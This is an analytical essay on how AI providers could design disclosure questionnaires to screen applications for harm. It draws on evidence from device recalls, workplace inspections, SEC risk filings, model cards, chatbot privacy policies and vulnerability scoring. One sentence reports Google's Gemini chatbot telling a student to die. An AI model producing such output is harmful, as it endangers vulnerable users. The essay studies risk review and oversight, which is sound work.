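*PROACTIVE-AI* (Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa, 2026) seems to offer direct evidence about companies. Its model predicts recalls of AI devices from facts such as the size of the clinical trial and the manufacturer's name, which was among the three most influential features. In the main test, the model flagged 13 devices, including 10 of the 12 that were recalled.

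Those results probably overstate how well the model can predict recalls. The data on recalled and non-recalled devices had different formats and columns, and a language model filled in missing values, mostly for the recalled devices. The prediction model could have learned to recognise which file a device came from, which wouldn't help with a new product. A convincing test would collect the same facts in the same way for every device and predict recalls that hadn't yet happened.

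### What workplace inspections suggest about past records

The best evidence on past records comes from workplace safety rather than AI. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners can each year inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, so they need to predict where people will get hurt. For a programme that ran from 1999 to 2014, OSHA surveyed workplaces in hazardous industries and listed those whose injury rates had been highest two years earlier. Local offices that couldn't visit every workplace on their list inspected a random selection.

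*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used that random selection to compare ways of choosing which workplaces to inspect. It estimated that inspecting those with the most injuries over the previous four years would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries as OSHA's method did. Compared with OSHA's method, inspecting the workplaces where machine learning predicted the most injuries would have prevented 2.1 times as many, and inspecting those where inspections were predicted to help most would have prevented 2.2 times as many.

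A simple four-year history thus achieved most of the gain. *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (Conversable Economist, 2024) attributes its advantage over OSHA's method to the large effect of luck on a single year's injuries. Suppose 1,000 ordinary workplaces average one injury a year and 50 dangerous ones average four. If injuries occur independently, about 19 of the ordinary workplaces will have four or more in a given year, as will about 28 of the dangerous ones. An inspector who visits all 47 will make 40% of the visits to ordinary workplaces. If the inspector instead requires 16 injuries over four years, about 27 dangerous workplaces will qualify and almost certainly no ordinary ones.

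The machine-learning model explained about 70% of the variation in later injuries at workplaces it hadn't seen. According to the appendix, Johnson and colleagues gave it data that included past injuries, hours worked, the injury rate in the same industry and inspection history. It predicted the number of injuries, whereas OSHA had ranked workplaces by rate, so some of the accuracy and some of the gain must come from identifying large workplaces. With AI applications, past incidents would likewise partly reflect how many users a developer has.

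It is somewhat uncertain how much the inspections reduced injuries. The published paper gives a 9% reduction in serious injuries over five years. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that the analysis the researchers had specified in advance found a 3% reduction, just short of statistical significance. The difference affects estimates of how many injuries the inspections prevented, but not the finding that past injuries help predict later ones.

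A record can also mislead. Small employers are less likely than large ones to report injuries, and the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that targeting by injury rate sends inspectors to many firms that follow the rules while missing dangerous firms that under-report. A firm with a bad record may also have fixed the problem already, and The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) says that the workplaces with the worst records aren't necessarily those where an inspection would prevent the most injuries.

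### From devices and workplaces to chatbots and agents

The findings about testing apply best to AI products that, like diagnostic devices, have a narrow task and a right answer. A tool that reads invoices or screens job applications can make errors that a trial on realistic cases would reveal. The argument is weaker for misuse. Testing a voice generator's accuracy would reveal little about how many customers will use it for fraud, and a more accurate voice might be more useful to fraudsters. A developer could instead test whether the product refuses harmful requests, but the recall studies provide no evidence about such tests.

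Even for predicting errors, asking only whether an application was tested is too crude. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reports that of the 13 AI devices in Ren and colleagues' data that had both a clinical study and a recall, only four came with details of the study's design. Only two reported results by age group. The developer of a tutoring chatbot could likewise say truthfully that it had tested the product, even if it had tested it only on adults.

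Test results also go out of date, and faster for software that changes every few weeks. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional modification per year after approval was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. The modifications may not have caused the recalls, since companies may modify troubled devices more often. A chatbot's developer may replace the underlying model, the instructions and the tools within months of launch, after which the original test no longer describes the product in use. A reviewer would need to know which version the developer tested and what has changed since.

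A past record is harder to use for AI applications than for workplaces, because a developer can change identity more easily than a factory can. Someone banned from an AI service can open another account, as the people behind the Russian "Stop News" operation did. Many developers are also new, and having no record isn't the same as having a good one. A past record would be most useful for established customers whose identity the provider has verified, if the provider uses several years of its own enforcement records and adjusts for how heavily each customer uses the service.

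## Whether applicants' answers can be relied on

Reviewers get most of their information about an application from its developer, including what the application can do, who checks its output and how the developer tested it. The developer's answers can be unreliable in four ways, which the table illustrates with an invented homework chatbot for schools.

| Problem with the answer | What the developer writes | The facts |
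|---|---|---|
| False | "We don't keep pupils' conversations" | The company keeps them for a year |
| Generic | "Like any AI, it can make mistakes" | It gets a third of chemistry questions wrong |
| Leaves out harms that cost the developer nothing | A list of risks to the company, such as losing a contract | Pupils can use it to write abuse about classmates |
| Out of date | "It can't search the web" | This was true until an update in March |

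Punishing applicants for lying would do little about problems other than false answers. For example, a generic answer, such as a statement that a person reviews every output, can be honest.

Providers don't appear to have published their records of how applicants answered and what happened afterwards. The best available evidence therefore comes from other documents in which companies and developers describe their risks or practices, such as financial filings, AI model documentation, and the privacy policies of custom chatbots.

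### What companies warned investors about

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe in regular filings their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A company may be liable if it misleads investors about such a risk. Allmendinger and colleagues used these filings to check whether companies had warned of the kinds of AI harm they were later involved in.

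The researchers used language models to sort 9,001 incidents into 24 risk types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities, and to identify the organisations that had supplied or deployed each system. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 of these organisations and sorted the passages about AI risks into the same 24 types. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, the main model agreed closely with a human coder (kappa of 0.92 and 0.89). They counted an incident as a match if a company involved had named that type of risk in the filings in force when the incident began.

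In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had named the first kind of harm in its filings but not the second.

For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and afterwards, so the researchers could also check whether it added the risk later.

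| When the company named the risk type | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies had named the risk type beforehand in 852 cases, or 44.8%. This is similar to the sensitivity of a question on a form, and a company could raise its own figure to 100% by naming all 24 risk types. The study can't measure precision, the share of warnings that were followed by an incident, because the researchers started from incidents and didn't count the warnings that no incident followed.

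How often companies warned of a risk varied by type of harm. Before or after the incident, they named the risk type for 67% of system failures, which include errors, false information and security holes, but for only 2% of "social system harms", meaning disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and the concentration of power. A reviewer would have only the warnings given before the incident, which covered 62% of system failures and 1% of social system harms.

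Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%), which is a reason not to rely on voluntary reports. The figure doesn't measure how often companies break rules, because they generally have no duty to report AI incidents publicly.

### How much of the match comes from naming many risks

Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had matched incidents simply by listing many risks. They randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year and recounted the matches, repeating this 1,000 times.

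Suppose a company has ten incidents in a year, six of them system failures and four of them social harms, and its filings name only system failures, so six of the ten match. After the labels are shuffled among the ten incidents, six still have the label "system failure", so six still match. But these six are now random, and on average they include 60% of the original system failures and 60% of the original social harms.

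In the real data, the overall share also stayed at about 45%. As the example shows, it could hardly have changed unless a company altered its filings during the year, so it doesn't show whether companies can foresee their own incidents. The difference between types of harm is more informative. Shuffling produced matches for 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms, a gap of 25 percentage points, because system failures happened more often at companies and in years with high overall match rates. The actual gap was 61 points, so the other 36 points come from which risks companies chose to name.

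Many of the matches were also weak. Two language models each compared 94 matched incidents with the company's earlier warnings and classed 89 of the warnings as describing the kind of harm that occurred, but one classed only 46 as specific to the kind of system or use involved. More than half of these came from Tesla, which had described crashes involving its driver-assistance system. Most of the general warnings came from Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. One of Microsoft's was "AI algorithms may be flawed." If the sample is typical, only about 22% of the 1,901 incidents followed a specific warning.

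The match rate has improved, but probably not because companies know their own products better. The share of incidents whose risk type the company never named fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of companies naming any AI harm rose from 13% to 57%. Only 6% of companies' first mentions of a risk type came within a year of their own incident of that type. Most companies seem to have been reacting to ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the attention that followed. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of more than 30,000 annual filings, also found that over 43% of companies mentioned AI risks, often in vague, standard language.

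### Harms that cost the company nothing

Allmendinger and colleagues think companies leave out social harms because they rarely face consequences for them. Someone who suffers discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain, sue or stop using the product, but hardly anyone can sue over damage to public debate. The results partly fit this explanation. Companies named the risk type for almost no social harms, but they also failed to name it for more than half of discrimination and privacy incidents.

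Fraud follows the same pattern. In 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams or manipulation, companies had never named that type of risk, although one might expect investors to care about crime on a company's platform. In most of these cases, someone other than the company had misused the system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The victims lost the money, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

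The researchers could see what companies disclosed, but not what each incident cost. Some companies may have left out expensive harms. Amazon had named the risk type beforehand in only 8 of 150 incidents, and Apple in 12 of 72. Many of these incidents harmed the company as well as other people, but they may have been too small to matter to investors in such large companies.

The SEC asks about risks that matter to investors, so a company whose filing leaves out harm to the public may be answering correctly. A developer might mention such harm if a reviewer asked who else the product could hurt. The filings also describe whole companies rather than single applications. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI, which was not registered, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The study has especially little evidence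 about misuse, because incidents involving malicious actors made up 43% of the full collection but only 8% of the incidents that could be compared with filings.

### What happened when cybersecurity warnings became routine

Studies of cybersecurity filings are a better test of whether warnings predict harm, because they include companies that had no breach. In *The Association between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk*, Wang, Rees and Kannan (2009) searched the news for breaches at listed companies from 1997 to 2008 and found 62 companies that had been breached. They collected the security warnings from the annual report each had published before its breach, and from one annual report by each of 62 companies chosen at random from those with no reported breach.

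This produced 77 warnings, 43 from companies that had a breach and 34 from those that didn't. The researchers grouped the warnings by wording and trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases with a series of simple rules, to tell which ones had preceded a breach. It was right about 77% of the time, compared with 56% for always guessing "breach". In the published version, Wang, Kannan and Ulmer (2013) report that breaches were less likely to follow warnings that discussed how the company was reducing the risk.

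The model would be much less useful to a reviewer than the 77% figure implies, because half of the companies in the study had been chosen for their breaches. If 1% of 10,000 companies had a breach in a given year, and the model were right about 77% of the companies with a breach and 77% of those without, it would flag 77 companies that had a breach and 2,277 that didn't. About 3% of the companies it flagged would have had a breach.

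In October 2011 the SEC issued guidance on how companies should disclose cybersecurity risks. Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, tested whether the presence of a cybersecurity risk disclosure was related to incidents that companies later reported. The association was statistically significant before the guidance but not after it. They suggest that the guidance may have led companies to disclose these risks whether or not they were particularly exposed.

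An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone lying. Of 1,000 companies, 200 have weak security and each have a 10% chance of a breach per year, while the other 800 each have a 1% chance. At first, 150 of the weak companies and 100 of the others mention the risk of a breach. After new guidance, 190 of the weak companies and 700 of the others mention it.

| | Breaches at companies that mention the risk | Breaches at companies that don't | Rate ratio |
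|---|---|---|---|
| Before the guidance | 16 of 250 (6.4%) | 12 of 750 (1.6%) | 4.0 |
| After the guidance | 26 of 890 (2.9%) | 2 of 110 (1.8%) | 1.6 |

A warning is now much less informative, even though no company has become safer or more dangerous. With only two breaches in the smaller group, the remaining difference would also be hard to distinguish from chance.

How a company words a warning may stay informative for longer than whether it gives one. Li, No and Wang found that the length of the warnings was also related to later incidents. *Cybersecurity Risk* (Florakis, Louca and colleagues, 2020) scored 5,534 companies by how closely their warnings resembled those of companies that had recently suffered a major attack. The highest-scoring companies tended to write that increasingly sophisticated hackers were hard to defend against, while the lowest-scoring tended to emphasise that they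 could cope. The share of companies scoring zero fell from 49% in 2011 to 11% in 2018, as language like that of the attacked companies became widespread.

An increase of one standard unit in the score raised the probability of a later attack by 93%. The researchers identified only 175 attacks, and their main sample had 35,308 annual observations, so the probability would rise from very roughly 0.5% to 1%. Higher scores were also correlated with features, such as company size, that earlier research had linked to attacks, so a reviewer who already knew those features might learn less from the text.

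Stricter rules haven't necessarily made the answers more informative. Since the end of 2023, the SEC has required companies to describe in detail how they manage cybersecurity. In *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, Haapamäki and Sihvonen (2026) examined 3,440 of these descriptions and judged their quality by length, repetition and specificity. Quality depended mainly on company size, along with factors such as finances, the auditor and what similar companies had written. Past cyber incidents and serious weaknesses in a company's IT systems made no detectable difference. Haapamäki and Sihvonen point out that a vague description may be a sensible precaution, because attackers can read the filings. A confidential form would reduce that problem, but large companies could still submit the best-written answers because they have more lawyers.

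In a compulsory AI review, reviewers will probably learn little from a mention of a risk once every developer has to mention some. Missing information was a warning sign for medical devices, but it will be harder to spot if the form doesn't accept blanks. Specific details are more promising, although developers may learn to copy whatever wording gets applications approved.

### Model cards and the harms that followed

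In a model card, a developer describes an AI model's intended uses, limits and risks. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Only 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks, down from 17% in 2022. In 52,983 of those, the developer had left the template's default text unchanged, and 96% of all the risk sections were exact duplicates of another.

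The researchers extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from the cards that had real content. They then compared the types of risk with the types of harm in 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

| Type of risk or harm | Share of the risks developers listed | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
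| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Developers mostly wrote about problems they could find by testing their own model, such as biased output or poor performance on long texts, and much less about what other people might do with it. When they did mention a feature that could enable misuse, the description could be too vague to help. One video model's model card listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk, which could refer to anything from a fake dating profile to a forged political speech.

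Rao and colleagues compared the cards and incidents only in aggregate, without matching each card to what happened with that model. Most models on Hugging Face may never have been involved in an incident, and the incident database probably overrepresents deepfakes. They also counted duplicates, so a few widely copied cards could strongly affect the percentages. Still, the gap for malicious use is large enough that a provider shouldn't rely on developers to raise the subject themselves.

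Model developers also have an excuse that application developers don't. Someone who uploads a general language model can't know what others will build with it, while the developer of a dating app knows the app will introduce strangers to each other.

### What custom chatbots disclose and what they collect

Custom GPTs are closer to the applications in a disclosure review. They are versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular purpose and can publish in a store. Some include "Actions", which connect the chatbot to outside services and may send them a user's data.

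*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) covers 119,274 custom GPTs and 4,592 Actions. The researchers used a language model to identify the data each Action collected and compare it with its privacy policy. Nearly half of the Actions collected five or more kinds of data, but only 5.8% had policies that clearly disclosed what they collected. In most cases, the policy did not mention the data. Several Actions collected sensitive information such as passwords, although OpenAI explicitly forbids this.

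*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) reports a more reassuring result. A language model compared the instructions of 1,293 GPTs with the data they collected and flagged only 18 (1.4%) as potentially collecting data they didn't need.

The two results are compatible because a chatbot can have a good reason to collect information that its privacy policy doesn't mention. A recipe chatbot might ask about allergies, for example. Together, the studies suggest that incomplete disclosure is far more common than data collection unrelated to a chatbot's purpose. The 1.4% could be too low, because a developer can justify collecting almost anything by giving the chatbot a broad purpose such as "personal assistant". Both results depend on a language model's judgement, and neither comparison measured whether anyone was harmed.

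### Answers that were true at first

An answer can become misleading if the developer doesn't update it. In the filings study, companies named the relevant type of risk both before and after 845 incidents. They left the warning unchanged after 378 of these incidents, and after another 368 they changed the text without adding anything about the risk. So after 88% of the 845 incidents, an investor who read the next filing would have learned nothing new about a risk that had just materialised.

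A company can break the law by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred. A warning that hackers "may" steal the company's data, though true, can mislead investors if hackers have already done so. Altaba (formerly Yahoo), Facebook and Pearson have each settled SEC charges of this kind. Altaba agreed to pay $35 million and Facebook $100 million.

Answers about AI applications can go out of date much faster than an annual report does, and the developer may not know it. The company that supplies the model can change how the model behaves without telling the businesses that use it.

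### Why it can still be worth asking

A provider can hold a developer to a written answer. If a developer states that its agent can't spend money and the agent then buys something, the provider can cut off access without proving what the developer intended. This works only for specific answers, because no event could prove "AI can make mistakes" false. Similarly, under US securities law, investors may be able to sue over a misleading half-truth but generally not over a company's silence alone, although the SEC can still act on silence. The SEC settlements show that a regulator can punish misleading statements about risk, but they don't show that other companies became more accurate as a result.

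A form can also establish who is responsible for which risk. In the filings study, companies had named the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they had supplied the system, but in 24% where they had only deployed it. Deployers may think their supplier is responsible for AI faults, or cover them with a general warning about defective products. If supplier and deployer both have to state in writing who will monitor the system and who will stop it, neither can later claim to have relied on the other. Nobody seems to have measured whether requiring these statements prevents harm.

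Filling in a form may also make a developer think about an application's risks. Industry experts told Haapamäki and Sihvonen that the main value of the new cybersecurity rules was that they made companies formalise their internal documentation, not that they informed the market. *RiskRAG* (2025) describes a tool that drafts a risk report from similar model cards and past incidents, giving priority to risks that apply to many uses or have already caused harm. A developer might learn from the draft about a danger they hadn't considered. But they could also paste it in unread, and the reviewer would then receive a detailed and plausible answer even though the developer hadn't thought about the risks.

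The strongest evidence that disclosure can reduce harm comes from mining. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research which found that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite a case in which AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates between groups of people after an independent audit published those gaps. By contrast, Cruise recalled its driverless cars' software and Snap added safeguards to My AI under pressure from regulators or the press, not because of anything they had disclosed. The mine safety records and the audit contained specific figures about past performance, and it is much harder to give a standard answer when asked for such figures than when asked to describe what might go wrong.

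## How to decide which questions to ask

A question on a disclosure form has costs even when every answer is honest. Developers spend time answering it, reviewers spend time reading the answers, and harmless products wait while somebody checks them. The question is worth asking only if it improves enough decisions to make up for that. An organisation can work this out in six steps:

1. Name the harm it wants to prevent and the decision that an answer could change.
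2. Drop any question whose possible answers would all lead to the same decision.
3. Estimate the sensitivity and precision of each remaining question.
4. Price the review, including the cost of delaying harmless products.
5. Leave to monitoring whatever shows up only in use.
6. Compare the answers with what happened later, and revise the form.

### Starting from a decision

The questions have to be chosen with a specific harm in mind, because an answer that helps predict one kind of harm may not help predict another. For example, clinical testing is linked to fewer recalls, but knowing whether an application was clinically tested is little help in predicting fraud.

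In the second step, the organisation can write down what the reviewer will do after each possible answer. The reviewer can usually approve the product, refuse it, require a change, examine it more closely, or monitor it more closely after launch. Suppose a form asks who the end users are. If the reviewer would approve a homework chatbot on the same conditions for schoolchildren and adults, the answer makes no difference and the organisation can drop the question. If the reviewer would require a test of long conversations for children, the question should stay, but "Do you expect users under 18?" would get the same information faster.

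Some questions have another purpose, such as getting a developer to promise in writing to keep logs. The organisation can put those promises in its terms of use instead of paying a reviewer to read the answers.

### Pricing one question

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 applications in a year, and 50 of them would cause serious harm without a review. The provider asks whether the product's output will reach people who aren't its users. The question flags 2,000 applications, including 30 of the 50. Its sensitivity is 60%, and its precision is 1.5%, three times the base rate of 0.5%.

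If reviewers spend four hours on each of the 2,000 flagged applications, they need 8,000 hours, or 267 hours for each harmful application flagged. If they instead picked 2,000 applications at random, they would expect to find ten harmful ones, at 800 hours each.

Flagging a harmful application doesn't prevent the harm. The reviewer still has to recognise the problem, and the developer has to fix it or give up the product. The full calculation is therefore

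Net benefit = (h × e × L) − (N × a) − (F × r) − (W × d)

The first bracket is the harm averted, where *h* is the number of harmful applications flagged, *e* is the share of those in which the review prevents the harm, and *L* is the average loss from each harm. The other brackets are the costs of *N* developers answering the questions at *a* each, reviewers examining *F* flagged applications at *r* each, and *W* harmless products waiting at *d* each.

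Suppose an hour of anyone's time costs €80, an answer takes 15 minutes, a delay costs a harmless product €500, and reviewers prevent harm from half of the harmful applications they examine. Answering then costs €200,000, reviewing €640,000 and delay €985,000. The provider and its customers together spend €1,825,000 to prevent 15 harms, so the question is worth asking if the average harm costs more than about €122,000. Delay accounts for more than half of the total, but the provider could easily leave it out of its budget because developers bear that cost.

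A provider that has never run such a review won't know *h*. It can start with past cases of serious harm, look up how each developer described the product at the time, and count how many the question would have flagged. That gives an estimate of sensitivity. It can then try the question on a random sample of ordinary applications to see what share it would flag. Precision follows from these figures and the base rate:

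precision = sensitivity × base rate ÷ share flagged

In the example, that is 60% × 0.5% ÷ 20%, or 1.5%. The reliability of the estimate depends on the past cases used to make it. With 50 cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 46% to 72%. If there are no past cases, the provider can ask experts for a plausible range, but should then label the question as a matter of judgement.

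### When a second question pays

Suppose the provider also asks whether the product can imitate real people, but only for the 2,000 applications already flagged. The answer is yes for 500 of them, including 24 of the 30 harmful ones, so precision rises to 4.8%. Reviewing those 500 takes 2,000 hours, or 83 for each harmful application among them. The total cost, including the extra answers, falls to €638,000, but reviewers prevent 12 harms instead of 15.

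Using the imitation question saves €1,187,000 but allows three more harms, a saving of about €396,000 per additional harm. It therefore saves money overall if the average harm costs less than €396,000. The table shows the same comparison for the other options.

| Policy | Applications reviewed | Harms prevented | Total cost | Best if the average harm costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | €0 | less than €53,000 |
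| Ask about outsiders and imitation | 500 | 12 | €638,000 | €53,000 to €396,000 |
| Ask about outsiders only | 2,000 | 15 | €1,825,000 | €396,000 to €635,000 |
| Review everything, with no screening question | 10,000 | 25 | €8,175,000 | more than €635,000 |

Screening questions are useful in the middle of this range, where harm is serious enough to justify some reviews but not serious enough to justify reviewing everyone. Even when reviewing everyone is justified, it would take 40,000 hours, or about 25 full-time reviewers. A provider without that many people would still need a question to decide whom to review first.

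The imitation question also has to give the provider new information. Selecting 500 of the 2,000 applications at random would have kept only seven or eight of the 30 harmful ones. A reviewer who had time for 500 and took them in order of arrival would probably do no better.

### Rare catastrophes

A question with very low precision can still be worth asking if the harm is severe enough. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 applications could help users attack computer networks, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe within a year. A question that identified all 100 would have a precision of 0.1%, a fifth of the base rate for ordinary serious harm.

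Reviewers might spend 40 hours on each of these applications, and the delay might cost each developer €5,000. Including the cost of collecting answers from all 10,000 developers, the total is about €1 million a year. If reviewers prevent half of the catastrophes, they will prevent one every 20 years on average, so asking the question is worth the cost if a catastrophe costs more than about €20 million. If a catastrophe costs €1 billion, the expected benefit is €50 million a year.

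The weak point in this calculation is the assumed chance of 1 in 1,000. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the break-even loss rises to about €2 billion, and the question isn't worth asking to prevent a €1 billion catastrophe. The provider can't tell from its own records which figure is right, because even at the higher probability it would expect only one catastrophe in ten years. Anyone can justify almost any question by imagining a large enough disaster, so the provider should write down the probability and loss it has assumed and check whether the question is still worth asking with lower figures.

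### How few facts can be enough

Research in other fields suggests that people often predict better when they collect a few relevant facts and combine them by a fixed rule, so a longer form may not improve reviewers' judgement.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Dawes compared people's overall judgements with simple scores in five datasets. A score that gave every fact equal weight did better than the average judge in all five. At the University of Oregon, for instance, the admissions committee's ratings of psychology students correlated at 0.19 with the ratings that professors later gave them. An equally weighted sum of test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's previous university correlated at 0.48. A sum with weights fitted to past students correlated at only 0.38 when applied to other students.

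People still have to choose which facts to record and know whether each one raises or lowers the risk. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the details the same doctors had recorded did. A disclosure reviewer could similarly record whether a product handles private data and whether its developer tested it, then add up points instead of forming an overall impression.

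Dawes found that weights fitted to past cases may need 15 or 20 cases per fact before they predict better than equal weights. A compromise, which *Psychological AI* calls "select-regress-and-round", is to choose a few facts, fit their weights to past cases, and round the weights.

The Oregon study is an imperfect guide to AI applications for two reasons. Every student in the study received a rating, but only 1 in 200 applications in the example causes serious harm. If a provider needs 15 or 20 harmful cases per fact, its 50 cases are enough to fit weights for only two or three facts. Adding up points also works badly when facts are dangerous mainly in combination, so a form should treat the three permissions that together allow data theft as one item.

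*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compares short and long lists more directly. A model with two facts, a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, predicted recidivism about as well as COMPAS did with 137. People with little or no expertise in criminal justice also did about as well as COMPAS.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with nearly the same result, but found that people did well only under favourable conditions. In the original data, 48% of defendants reoffended, and participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right. When participants had to predict arrests for violent crime, which had a base rate of 11%, COMPAS was right 89% of the time and people without feedback were right 60% of the time. Always predicting no arrest would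 also have been right 89% of the time. Participants overestimated the risk even though they had been told the base rate repeatedly. Disclosure reviewers face a much lower base rate and may seldom learn what happened to the products they approved.

Extra facts helped the statistical model but not the people. In one dataset, participants without feedback saw 15 facts about each defendant, and the half they ranked as riskiest contained 58% of those who reoffended, compared with 80% for the model's riskiest half. A long form may therefore be useful to an organisation with enough past outcomes to build a model, but much less useful to a reviewer who reads the answers unaided. Recidivism is easier to study than AI harm, because courts and police record arrests systematically and facts such as a defendant's age don't depend on how the defendant describes them.

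Collecting more facts may improve a model's predictions very little, even when it has plenty of data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a project in which 160 teams of researchers predicted six outcomes, including school grades and eviction, for American families with a 15-year-old child. The teams had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best predictions scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best predictions were only somewhat better than those from a model with four variables.

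AI applications may be easier to predict than families because their design rules out some harms. For example, a chatbot without access to payments can't spend a customer's money. But applications may also be harder to predict, because a developer can replace the model or add a tool overnight.

### When more facts do help

Software security is the closest parallel, and a long list of facts has proved useful there. Companies learn of far more software flaws than they can fix at once. Many companies rank the flaws with CVSS, which scores severity from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Similarly, how bad an AI application's errors could be is a different question from how likely the application is to cause harm.

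*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) reports that fixing 61 software flaws selected by an early version of the model would cover as many exploited flaws as fixing all 432 with the top severity score. That version had 16 variables, few enough for a spreadsheet, and the third had about 1,500, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) tested the first and third versions on attempted attacks in December 2022, using a measure that combines precision and sensitivity and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. Ranking flaws by severity scored 0.05, the first version 0.30 and the third 0.78. A company that fixed every flaw with a severity of 7 or more would have fixed 58% of all published flaws and covered 82% of those that attackers tried to exploit. With the third version of EPSS, it could have covered the same share by fixing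 7.3% of published flaws.

A more recent test shows how much such results depend on which outcome is measured. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) compared how many exploited flaws each score would have caught if a company could examine only 5% of all flaws, a month after they were published. It counted a flaw as exploited if the US government's cybersecurity agency added it to a public list within the next 180 days.

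| | Published March–December 2025 | Published January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws compared | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Later added to the list | 40 | 11 |
| Flaws selected by each score | 1,919 | 758 |
| Listed flaws that severity caught | 5 | 4 |
| Listed flaws that EPSS caught | 16 | 3 |

EPSS did much better in 2025, but the difference in early 2026 is too small to interpret. Its precision was below 1% in both periods because only about 0.1% of flaws reached the list. By comparison, roughly 4% of all published flaws had attempted attacks in December 2022. A provider could likewise find that a question has high precision for any breach of its rules but very low precision for serious injury.

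Selecting flaws by severity score also left most of the choice to an arbitrary rule. In 2025, 1,678 of the 1,919 places went to flaws tied at 9.8, and Martinuz and Ceravolo filled those places in order of publication. Depending on how they broke the tie, the selection could have included from three to nine of the listed flaws. A form with a few yes-or-no questions will also produce many ties. If reviewers can't examine every flagged application, the provider should decide in advance how to choose among them, perhaps by expected number of users or at random.

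The provider in the example has much less data to learn from than EPSS does. Empirical Security, which helps develop EPSS, reports evidence of about 12,000 exploited flaws every month. The provider sees 50 serious harms a year, so it would take 240 years to see 12,000. People also write their own answers on a disclosure form and can learn which ones get a product approved. For most providers, a few questions, each worth a fixed number of points, are therefore a more realistic start than a large model.

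### Short and long reviews in use

Microsoft uses a few criteria to decide which products need specialist attention. Its policies have defined "Sensitive Uses" as those that could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a specialist team that gives hands-on counselling for high-impact and higher-risk uses, with healthcare and the sciences as notable growth areas.

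According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the company supported more than 450 reviews of Sensitive Uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. These figures measure how much reviewing took place, but to judge the triggers for review, an outsider would need to know how many of the products that later caused harm had met one.

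Canada's federal government uses a longer form, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which has roughly 100 questions. Departments complete it before they automate certain decisions about the public. The answers add up to a score that places the system in one of four impact levels, and departments have stricter duties at higher levels. This resembles one of Dawes's simple scores, with officials choosing the points. The total affects a decision, but many individual answers may change the score without changing the level. Departments publish their completed assessments, so researchers could test whether 20 of the questions would put most systems in the same level as all 100.

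NPR reported in 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, with product teams usually getting an instant decision after filling in a questionnaire. Suppose that, in the earlier example, an automated review of the 2,000 flagged applications costs €2 each, causes no delays, and prevents harm in a tenth of the harmful ones instead of half. It would prevent three harms at €68,000 each, while human reviewers would prevent 15 at €122,000 each. Automation is cheaper per harm prevented, but human review would still be worth paying for if the average harm cost more than about €135,000, which is what it would cost to prevent each of the 12 additional harms.

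Some programmes in 2026 verify users before giving them access to advanced cyber capabilities. That makes sense where defenders and attackers want the same help, such as finding a flaw in software, because a reviewer can't tell them apart by reading a description of the product. Identity is also easier to check than intentions. But someone can steal a verified account, and a verified employee can misuse one.

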